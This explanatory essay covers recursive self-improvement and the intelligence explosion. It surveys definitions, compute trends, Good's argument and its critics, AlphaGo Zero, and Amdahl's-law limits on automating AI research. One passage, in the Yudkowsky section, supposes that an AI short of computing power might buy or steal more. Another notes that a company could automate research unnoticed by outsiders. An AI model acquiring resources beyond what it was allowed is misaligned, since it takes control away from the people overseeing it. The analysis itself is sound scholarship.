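# Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion: what happens as AI takes over AI research

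## What recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to developing their own successors. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI-driven research makes AI capabilities grow ever faster, far beyond the earlier trend. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them. The paper, whose 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, says that this might soon set off an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious.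 Its rough calculation suggests that the feedback is still too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

Writers use both "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" in several senses. Some knowledge of what AI research involves makes these senses easier to tell apart.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings. The developer chooses a design and data, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the settings until the network performs well. Much of AI research is a search for better designs, data and training procedures.

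Researchers start with an idea, such as a new network architecture or a new mix of training text. A full-sized training run is far too expensive to test each idea, so they use small models. They train one with the change and one without it, compare the two, and estimate whether the change would also help at full size. The estimate can be wrong, because a change that helps a small model may do little for a large one.

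Ideas that pass go into the large training run. In its first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Current runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task with a checkable result, such as a mathematical problem or a programming job, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes this stage as a major part of current practice that uses a lot of computing power.

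The developer's staff then run the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, and look for faults and dangerous abilities. They decide whether to release the model, and they also get ideas for the next one from what they find.

People once did all of this work. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide it into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). By their account, Anthropic's model Claude now does much of the engineering and can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified well. People still choose most of the goals. They decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach, a skill researchers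 call research taste. Anthropic is describing its own product here, but Favaro and Clark acknowledge that Claude still falls well short of people in this kind of judgement.

### Computing power and the measures of progress

Every step of development needs compute, or computing power. Training compute is used for the final training run, and experiment compute is used for the trials before it. Inference compute runs finished models, for customers or for the company's own research. Inference compute matters more as AI systems take over research, because it limits how many of them can work at once and how long each can spend on a problem. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among all three uses.

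Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite rates of about threefold a year for image recognition and about sixfold for modern models across a range of benchmarks. Over five years, 2.5-fold a year compounds to roughly a hundredfold gain and sixfold a year to nearly eight-thousandfold, so a forecast depends heavily on which estimate it uses.

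Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, through better chips and much larger spending. Capabilities could therefore rise faster because developers bought more chips, even if AI contributed nothing to its own development.

Capability is harder to measure than efficiency. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. A single benchmark can't distinguish good models once they all score near the maximum, but a combined scale can continue across old and new tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead uses a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic gives horizons of about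 four minutes for Claude Opus 3, in March 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails about half of the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that it can work reliably for 12 hours.

Both measures have flaws, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. METR could say only that the horizon of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours, because its tasks included too few long ones. Points on an index like the ECI have no natural size, so ten points near the top of the scale may represent a larger or smaller improvement than ten points lower down. Whether progress looks steady or accelerating can depend on that difference.

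### Rival definitions

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. His definition applies whether capabilities then explode, improve at some multiple of the old pace, or gain a little and stall. Genewein and colleagues also define it broadly, as AI helping with AI research and the improved systems helping further. They think weak loops of this kind are arguably running already, for example where AI helps write research code or tunes the settings of a training run.

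Under both definitions, the loop can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and machines together, provided that the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. More use of AI does not by itself show that this is happening. Neither definition requires a program that rewrites its own code, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states explicitly, although the word "self" suggests one.

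Favaro and Clark use Anthropic's much stricter definition, under which recursive self-improvement means an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. They say that AI has not reached this point and may never do so. By Ord's definition, recursive self-improvement has been going on for years.

Press coverage has mixed the two senses. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* used the term for AI merely speeding up AI research, a month before Anthropic published its stricter definition. Scientific American then paraphrased that definition as AI building its successors "with little human input", which is weaker than Anthropic's "fully autonomously". *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as claiming to see early signs of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, while Anthropic says "we are not there yet". The two companies may be defining the term differently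 rather than disagreeing about the facts.

Cunningham and colleagues keep the term in their title, but they find that it is used inconsistently, so they analyse self-sustaining acceleration instead. This means that capabilities grow at a rising rate while human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay the same. It does not require AI to do all the research. They also distinguish being able to automate research from actually automating it. A company might own AI systems that match its researchers at equal cost and still employ the researchers, because regulation requires it or because the company is slow to change.

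According to *ReSI* (2026), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a series of programs in which each version is better at optimising the versions after it. A program that only modifies itself, or improves within a fixed algorithm, does not qualify. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes AI that improves the products of research, such as a faster training method, from AI that improves the research process itself.

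In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on "self-improving" AI and examined what determines whether a change counts as an improvement. Nearly all the papers study bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test such as a proof checker. Few study the open-ended process that people worry could lead to an explosion. In that process, the system would also change the test or the way it improves itself, so there would be no fixed outside standard for judging its progress.

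"Intelligence explosion" is ambiguous too. Chan and colleagues use it to mean a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time, a property of certain equations that is better called singular growth. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capabilities to become infinite. People who use these equations generally expect them to stop matching reality before that point, and claim only that they might describe a substantial part of the growth leading up to it.

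The broad sense of recursive self-improvement lets readers weigh the evidence for full automation and for acceleration separately, without assuming either.

### Four claims about one company

Tarn is an invented company with 1,000 researchers and a fixed stock of chips. Its models gain 10 points a year on a capability index whose points are all worth the same. At the end of the first year, Tarn starts using its own AI in its research. The figures below, also invented, show the yearly gain in four cases.

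| What happens at Tarn | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps the researchers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI does all the research | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Progress speeds up once | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Progress keeps speeding up | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

Suppose first that AI writes all of Tarn's code. Each researcher finishes programs four times faster, which is a large uplift, meaning a gain in productivity at a task from using AI. But researchers still have to wait for experiments to run on the same chips as before, so the models improve no faster. People also still choose every experiment, so AI does only part of the research.

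Suppose the last researcher leaves and AI takes over everything, including the choice of what to study. If the AI systems are exactly as good as the people they replaced, and no faster or more numerous, the yearly gain stays at 10 points. Tarn is then fully automated, but its progress has not accelerated. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) therefore treats whether progress accelerates after automation as an open question.

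In the third case, the AI researchers work around the clock and Tarn's progress doubles to 20 points a year. Each new model is a better researcher than the last, but the remaining problems are harder by the same degree, so the pace stays at 20. Tarn could also get this speed-up while keeping some of its staff. Anthropic thinks this kind of future is the most likely, with AI doing most of the work and people still setting directions and judging results.

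Progress keeps speeding up only if each model adds more to research than the growing difficulty of the problems takes away. In that case, Tarn's yearly gain rises from 20 points to 40 and then to 80, even though it has bought no chips and hired nobody. If Tarn had doubled its stock of chips every year, we could not conclude from the same gains that the acceleration was self-sustaining, because the new chips might explain them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the feedback can also weaken as some input runs short, so the acceleration could end after a spurt of growth, without an explosion.

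Tarn gains 20 points in the second year whether progress speeds up once or keeps speeding up, so an observer at the end of that year could not tell from the gains alone which was happening.

### Software loops and hardware loops

Tarn's chips stayed the same, so any feedback had to come through software. Chan and colleagues use "software" to mean the data, algorithms, code and working methods used in AI research. Tarn's AI might find a training method that needs half the compute, and the company could use it for the next model without waiting for a factory to make more chips.

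*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes two ways such gains feed back into research. More efficient AI provides more research labour from the same chips, as if there were more automated researchers. More capable AI can take on research tasks that previously needed a person. Greater efficiency alone would give Tarn more automated researchers, but they still could not do some of the work.

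Davidson and colleagues add two loops that run through hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI helps design better chips, which can run more or stronger AI. In the chip production loop, AI helps make more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include a further loop in their models, in which more capable AI raises economic output and part of the proceeds pays for more compute and data.

These loops differ greatly in speed. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues focus on software partly for that reason, and Genewein and colleagues expect chip manufacturing to dampen any feedback that depends on it. However, hardware loops increase the stock of compute, which a software loop can't do on its own. If AI research needs ever more compute for experiments, a software loop could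 stall where a slower loop that also produced chips would continue.

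## I. J. Good's argument and the objections to its premises

The case for an intelligence explosion goes back to a paragraph by I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Turing thought in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, and Good wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could work on designing a better one. Good's paragraph, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow.

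The argument needs five premises:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is better at it than any person.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself, and it does so.
4. The new machine does the same, and so does every machine after it.
5. Designers improve faster than design problems get harder.

Good left the fifth premise unstated, and Ord notes that the fourth is only implicit in Good's text. The third also needs some support, because a machine could be better than people at design and still be unable to improve on itself. To support it, the philosopher David Chalmers supposes in *The Singularity* (2010) that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. That machine can design a successor more intelligent than any machine people could design. Because the first machine is itself a human design,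 its successor must be more intelligent than it is. The same reasoning applies to the successor.

This gives an endless series of better machines, but an explosion also needs the fifth premise, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. For example, the second machine could be 10% more intelligent than the first, the third 5% more intelligent than the second, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would improve on the one before, but none would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

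Good's argument starts with a machine already far more intelligent than any human, which makes the second premise true almost by definition and puts most of the difficulty into the first. He supposed that if people could build a machine of about human level, doubling the cost could make it ultraintelligent. His argument doesn't cover machines that are better than people at some things and worse at others, like the ones AI companies now use in their research.

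A few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had imagined starting with a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then building one with that of a baby at many times the cost, and then a "baby Newton" for a small percentage more. People would educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good guessed that an "explosive" development in science, meaning one far faster than any science had ever seen, would happen in 1978.

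### Solomonoff's equations

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modeled the feedback mathematically in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). His model starts with machines about as good as a person at mathematics and science. The explosion comes from adding more of these machines as their price falls, so the equations don't require any machine to be more intelligent than a human.

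Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. When *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff then wrote two equations:

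d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

The first equation makes the community grow at the rate of spending times what each dollar buys. The second makes the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of the original size would double the computing power per dollar every four years, as he thought it was doing at the time. Eliminating *x* leaves one equation:

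d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Once *c* is large, the squared term dominates, and a community twice as large grows about four times as fast. For any positive level of spending, growth is singular, meaning that *c* reaches infinity at a finite date. That date is about four and a half years away with *R* at 1, 11 years away with *R* at 0.1, and about 21 and a half years away with *R* at 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

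Solomonoff, like later users of such equations, expected them to fail before that date. He still thought the scientific community would very likely grow to at least a hundred times its size at the time. He identified the model's weakest part as the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Past declines in cost had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted he had only faith that more would be discovered.

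The second equation contains Good's unstated premise. *A* is a constant, so a researcher always contributes the same percentage improvement, however much earlier researchers have found. If improvements get harder to find, *A* falls, and the singularity comes later or not at all. But Solomonoff had a reason to think his model was too cautious. Scientists share ideas through speech, a very narrow channel, while the parts of one large machine could share everything they hold, so he expected a machine with *n* times a person's processing capacity to be much more than *n* times as productive.

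Chalmers quotes a simpler version of the argument, based on speed alone, from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The argument supposes that computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work, and that AI systems do the research. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. All the doublings fit into four years. Chalmers separates this speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. A mind could think a million times faster than a person without having any ideas that a person couldn't have. The argument assumes that the whole design cycle speeds up along with the thinking, but factories and experiments may not.

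### Vinge and Yudkowsky

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in 1983, and his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* made it widely known. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. His main addition was the claim that people can no longer predict what will happen once minds smarter than ours are driving events. That might be true even if the smarter minds improved slowly, so it doesn't support the fifth premise.

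Ord credits the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's 2001 writing about a "seed AI", a program that could understand and rewrite its own design. A seed AI would need to be good at improving itself, and its other abilities could follow, whereas Good's machine had to surpass people at everything.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first nuclear chain reaction in 2008, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the comparison to set out what people disagree about. It starts from *k*, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to. A reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. In Enrico Fermi's 1942 pile, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because a small share of the neutrons emerged with a delay. If the pile had reached the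 same *k* without those delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky asks what the corresponding number is for thinking. When an AI works on improving itself, the improvement lets it do more work, and the number is how much more work it can do for each unit it puts in. He describes three possibilities.

If the return per unit reinvested is well below 1, self-improvement dies out. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an AI whose returns grow only with the logarithm of the work put in, because good ideas are rare among a vast number of bad ones. Suppose a million units of work bring a return of 6. If the AI puts those 6 units back in, the return rises by less than three millionths of a unit. If the return per unit is slightly above 1, growth is steady and exponential, much as it has been in the world economy for decades. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view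 to the economist Robin Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed that this was a fair account. If the return per unit is well above 1, an explosion follows, provided that the AI can reinvest quickly, for example by rewriting its own software without waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky's own case for high returns rests on human evolution. Our ancestors did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, even though the later change brought large gains in ability. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, the later steps should have taken far longer. He calls this short version "incredibly oversimplified". The argument also concerns natural selection, which changes brains by trial and error, and engineers may find different things easy and hard.

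An AI short of computing power might buy more, steal some, or find a method that needs less. He therefore thought the problem belonged with economics, where people already study how rational agents invest resources to get more resources. He did not rest his argument on the likeness to uranium, which cannot work around an obstacle in this way.

### Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's main contribution was to fill in the steps between human-level AI and Good's machine. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. "Soon" means within decades, and each premise holds only if there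 are no "defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop.

The middle premise requires that people produce the first AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not such a method. Copying a brain neuron by neuron may not be one either, because making the copy more exact would not make it more intelligent. A learning algorithm probably is, since engineers can refine it or train it for longer. Today's models come from learning algorithms, and developers have been extending them in both ways for years, so the evidence so far supports the premise well. The premise is less certain beyond human level, because systems would have no human examples at that level to learn from.

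Chalmers's last premise depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis makes Good's unstated premise exact, and Chalmers considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. It doesn't have to hold forever. If each system is 10% more capable than its designer, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, and the thesis can fail after that without affecting the conclusion.

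The thesis depends on the scale of measurement. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, where each doubling counts as an equal step. He therefore restricts it to scales that fit the ordinary meaning of "far more intelligent". Benchmark indexes such as the ECI have the same problem.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the fifth premise as a ratio, in which a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort applied to the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes.

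Suppose the system does all of its own design work, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. The outcome then depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence grows. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the increase in optimization power and intelligence grows by the same amount every year, as it did at the invented company Tarn when the yearly gain stayed at 20 points. If recalcitrance rises faster still, progress slows, even though every model is a better designer than the last.

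Bostrom argued that recalcitrance would probably be low around human level and that a takeoff lasting years or less was highly likely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) reports that in one of Bostrom's growth models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18. Almost all of the growth comes in the last few weeks. The ratio does not determine what recalcitrance is, so the forecast is only as good as the evidence about recalcitrance.

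### Objections to the first machine

Several philosophers and mathematicians have denied that people could build a machine with human-level intelligence. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that human minds surpass any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computer program can reproduce human thought. Chalmers answers that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need an ordinary computer. Dreyfus and Penrose both allow that the brain may be a mechanical system of another kind, in which case people could build a machine of that kind. John Searle objected that a machine might behave like a mind without understanding anything. This doesn't affect the argument, because a system that designs better AI has the same effects on the world whether or not it understands its work.

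Another objection is that intelligence may have a ceiling not far above the human level. In 1962 Good thought it "odds on" that machines had no such ceiling. He suggested that the human head may be near its maximum size because a larger one would make the body top-heavy, and that neurons may already be as small as they can get without too much noise. Neither limit applies to a machine. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the highest possible intelligence.

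Good's predicted date of 1978 was wrong, and so was his 1965 prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later withdrew. These failures are a good reason to distrust new predicted dates, but they don't show that such a machine is impossible. Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, and he criticizes the claims about what is supposed to follow.

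Modern versions of the argument can also omit Good's first premise. Chan and colleagues start with AI systems at the level of expert researchers. If these cost about as much to run as current systems, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Their number and speed would produce the rapid progress that Good expected from superior intelligence. This version is closer to Solomonoff's model than to Good's paragraph, and it is much easier to connect to present-day AI.

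### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, objected to the second and third premises in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always tied to a situation, because a brain works together with a body, an environment and a culture. Most of a person's ability to solve problems lies outside the brain, he wrote, in language, books, tools and institutions that took centuries to build. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely have an exceptional effect on the world, and that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed a mind greater than their own. In his view, civilisation improves minds and tools collectively and slowly, so high intelligence alone would not make a machine exceptionally good at designing other machines.

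Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis with the example of Turing, whose abilities were only somewhat greater than an average person's but who helped give the world the computer. But Turing also had generations of mathematics to draw on, colleagues to work with and wartime money behind him, so the comparison is much weaker evidence for the thesis than it first appears. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Thorstad makes the related objection that Chalmers treats intelligence and the ability to design as if they were the same.

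Surroundings can't be the whole explanation, however. A chimpanzee raised among people and books does not become a scientist, so something about the human brain lets people use the culture around them. And for AI research, an AI system at a research company already largely has the environment that Chollet considers essential. It learns from a large part of what people have written, and it works with the same code, tools and test results as the staff. Chan and colleagues note that AI research is mainly digital, with many clear measures of success, and that AI companies know their own working methods better than anyone.

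Chalmers has another answer that doesn't rely on general intelligence. The argument needs only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. People can create systems that program better than they do, and those systems can create still better programmers. If other abilities rise along with programming, they will explode too. This answers Thorstad's objection, since the ability in question is now the ability to design. It also narrows the conclusion, because an explosion in programming might improve scientific reasoning but leave diplomacy or practical judgement far behind. Chalmers calls the strength of these connections an open question.

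In the same essay, Chollet also argued that science is a self-improving system, because its discoveries yield instruments and methods for making more discoveries. Yet he said it has advanced at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists has grown exponentially, because each field gets harder as it matures. Thorstad later made this objection to the fifth premise with more data.

### Hanson and the rest of the economy

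Good pictured one machine building the next. Hanson doubted that any one machine, or the project that owns it, could outpace everyone else. He and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias.

Hanson's *Fund UberTool?* asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist reviewing a business plan. UberTool Corp has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions on rounds of mutual improvement, selling a few minor patents along the way but keeping the main advances to itself until it can dominate most of the world's industries. Most investors would refuse. Tools have always helped to make better tools, and Hanson calls the periods when this happens unusually fast "storms", which usually die down quickly. By his count, at most three in all of history have been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the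 world economy.

Hanson argued that innovation consists mostly of many small advances, made by firms that buy from and copy one another. A single project has access to few of these advances unless it trades with others, and when it trades, others learn about its own advances. He expected AI to follow the same pattern, with ability building up from many separate pieces of knowledge and no single insight putting one team far ahead.

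Yudkowsky replied that no earlier burst of innovation had improved the innovator's own brain. Farming, science and computers made people more productive, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge their brain, speed up its neurons or rewrite its basic methods. An AI could do the equivalent to itself. Past growth came from designers whose brains stayed the same, so its rate may be a poor guide to growth when the designer improves too.

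The two differed less about speed than this suggests. In 1998, Hanson predicted that if computers could run copies of human minds, world output would double every month to every year, rather than over decades as it does today. He argued against the idea that one project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world, but his position allows for an intelligence explosion across a whole industry.

The leading companies partly fit both pictures. Chan and colleagues record that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report wide use of AI in their research, so the feedback is happening at several companies at once, as Hanson would expect. Unlike UberTool, all three sell their tools. But they use new systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research before outsiders noticed. How far one company could pull ahead depends on how long it can keep its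 best methods secret.

### Thorstad and rising difficulty

Thorstad disputes the fifth premise directly, starting with the burden of proof. Proponents of what he calls the singularity hypothesis expect machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which would require very fast growth over a long period. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take 20 years, which is why most proponents assume growth faster than exponential. He argues that such a claim starts out improbable, so it needs strong evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations.

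His example of how rapid growth can mislead is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975 and for part of that time grew faster than exponentially. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the trend, and it reached infinity in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The curve fitted past growth well but left out whatever was going to slow it down.

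Thorstad next argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they got fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet the growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The example most relevant to AI is computer chips. Engineers doubled chip capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end the same rate of progress took 18 times as much research. Solomonoff's model treats *A* as constant, but it fell steeply in the industry he was modelling.

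An editor had already raised this worry in a note at the end of Good's 1962 essay, objecting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The editor's example, psychical research, was a poor choice, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

These figures show that research gets harder, but not that an AI-driven loop would slow down, because in such a loop the research force also grows. Chip companies, by contrast, had to find, train and pay every additional engineer. Suppose each improvement doubles the amount of AI research a company can do, but the next one takes more work than the last. If it takes one and a half times as much work, the company finishes it in three quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. If it takes three times as much, the company needs one and a half times as long,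 and progress slows. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that lean towards acceleration, with wide uncertainty.

Proponents can also meet the burden of proof by claiming less. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, distinguishes weak and strong versions of the hypothesis. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, but has much stronger arguments in its favor and faces weaker objections. Chalmers similarly concedes that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have at least some of the effects of an explosion. Thorstad's objection is strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, and much weaker against a burst that fades after a year or two.

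Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 working paper but "undersupported" in the published version. The second word fits his evidence better. Falling research productivity in other fields is a reason to demand an argument from those who expect an intelligence explosion, and according to the *Summary*, Thorstad finds Bostrom's lacking. Many of Bostrom's examples describe how an AI might improve rapidly without giving evidence that it would. Others assume what Bostrom needs to prove, such as the suggestion that we may be a single software insight away from an explosion.

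### AlphaGo Zero as a test case

Programmers tried to build self-improving systems long before anyone could measure the returns, and two of these projects failed at the step that Good's third premise requires. By 1985, as Solomonoff recounts, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several areas, but he could not get it to find good rules of thumb for its own operation.

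AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2017, is the best-known success at something resembling recursive self-improvement. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from games between strong human Go players. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played random moves at first. A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used those suggestions to look several moves ahead. The search found better moves than the network did alone. After each batch of self-play games, training adjusted the network to imitate the search's moves and predict the winner, which made the next search stronger.

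After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's best players online.

The result supports part of Good's argument. A system can improve repeatedly by learning from its own output, without human examples, and continue past the human level. That counts against a natural ceiling near human ability, at least in Go. It also counts against the worry about Chalmers's extension premise, since the method kept working when there was nobody better to learn from.

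AlphaGo Zero's results are not evidence for or against the second and third premises. The program got better at playing Go, but not at designing Go programs. DeepMind's researchers had written the learning algorithm, the search and the structure of the network, and all of these stayed the same throughout the run. Yampolskiy's definition of recursive self-improvement excludes improvement within a fixed algorithm, so AlphaGo Zero does not meet it. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with nearly the same method, but it had to start again from random play in each game because skill at one did not carry over to the others.

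The evidence also counts against the fifth premise. AlphaGo Zero's rating rose quickly in the first day or so and then more and more slowly. Stronger players have fewer mistakes left to correct, and AlphaGo Zero could not compensate for this because its learning method was fixed.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both saw the result as relevant to their debate. Yudkowsky took it as evidence against the view that ability accumulates from many small pieces, because one fairly simple design had surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the game within days. Hanson answered that success at a game with fixed rules and a clear winner is weak evidence about how many separate advances a general intelligence would need.

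Much of the system's improvement also depended on the rules of Go, which let it determine the winner of each of millions of games with almost no computation. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming relies on similar automatic checks. AI research can partly be checked this way too, since an AI agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the resulting model scores higher. But each test requires chips and time, and small-scale results can mislead.

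## What changes as human work in AI research shrinks towards zero

Many people who expect an intelligence explosion think it will come as AI takes over research from people. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, explains in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. How much the research speeds up depends largely on the work that people still do.

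### The limit on partial automation

Suppose a researcher at Tarn, the invented company, needs 100 working days for a project. She spends 5 days choosing a question, 15 designing experiments, 40 writing code, 25 running the experiments and 15 judging the results. Even if AI takes over the design, coding and running and does them instantly, she still needs 20 days to choose the question and judge the results, so the project can go at most five times faster.

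If AI also judges the results, only the 5 days of choosing remain, and the limit is 20 times. If AI then draws up a shortlist, so that the researcher needs just one day to pick a question, the limit is 100 times. In general, when AI takes over a share *s* of the work, the greatest possible speed-up is

1/(1 − *s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Real AI systems also take time. If AI works *k* times as fast as people, the speed-up is

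1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

With AI ten times as fast as people, Tarn's 80 days of automated work take 8 days. The project takes 28 days in all, a speed-up of about 3.6.

| Share of the work AI does | AI takes no time | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 20 | 6.9 | 17 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 | 100 |

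If AI is very fast, automating the last few percent of human work speeds up research more than all the automation before it, because each halving of the human share doubles the maximum overall speed-up. If AI is only ten times as fast as people, automating the last 5% gives a useful but hardly explosive gain, raising the overall speed-up from 6.9 times to 10 times.

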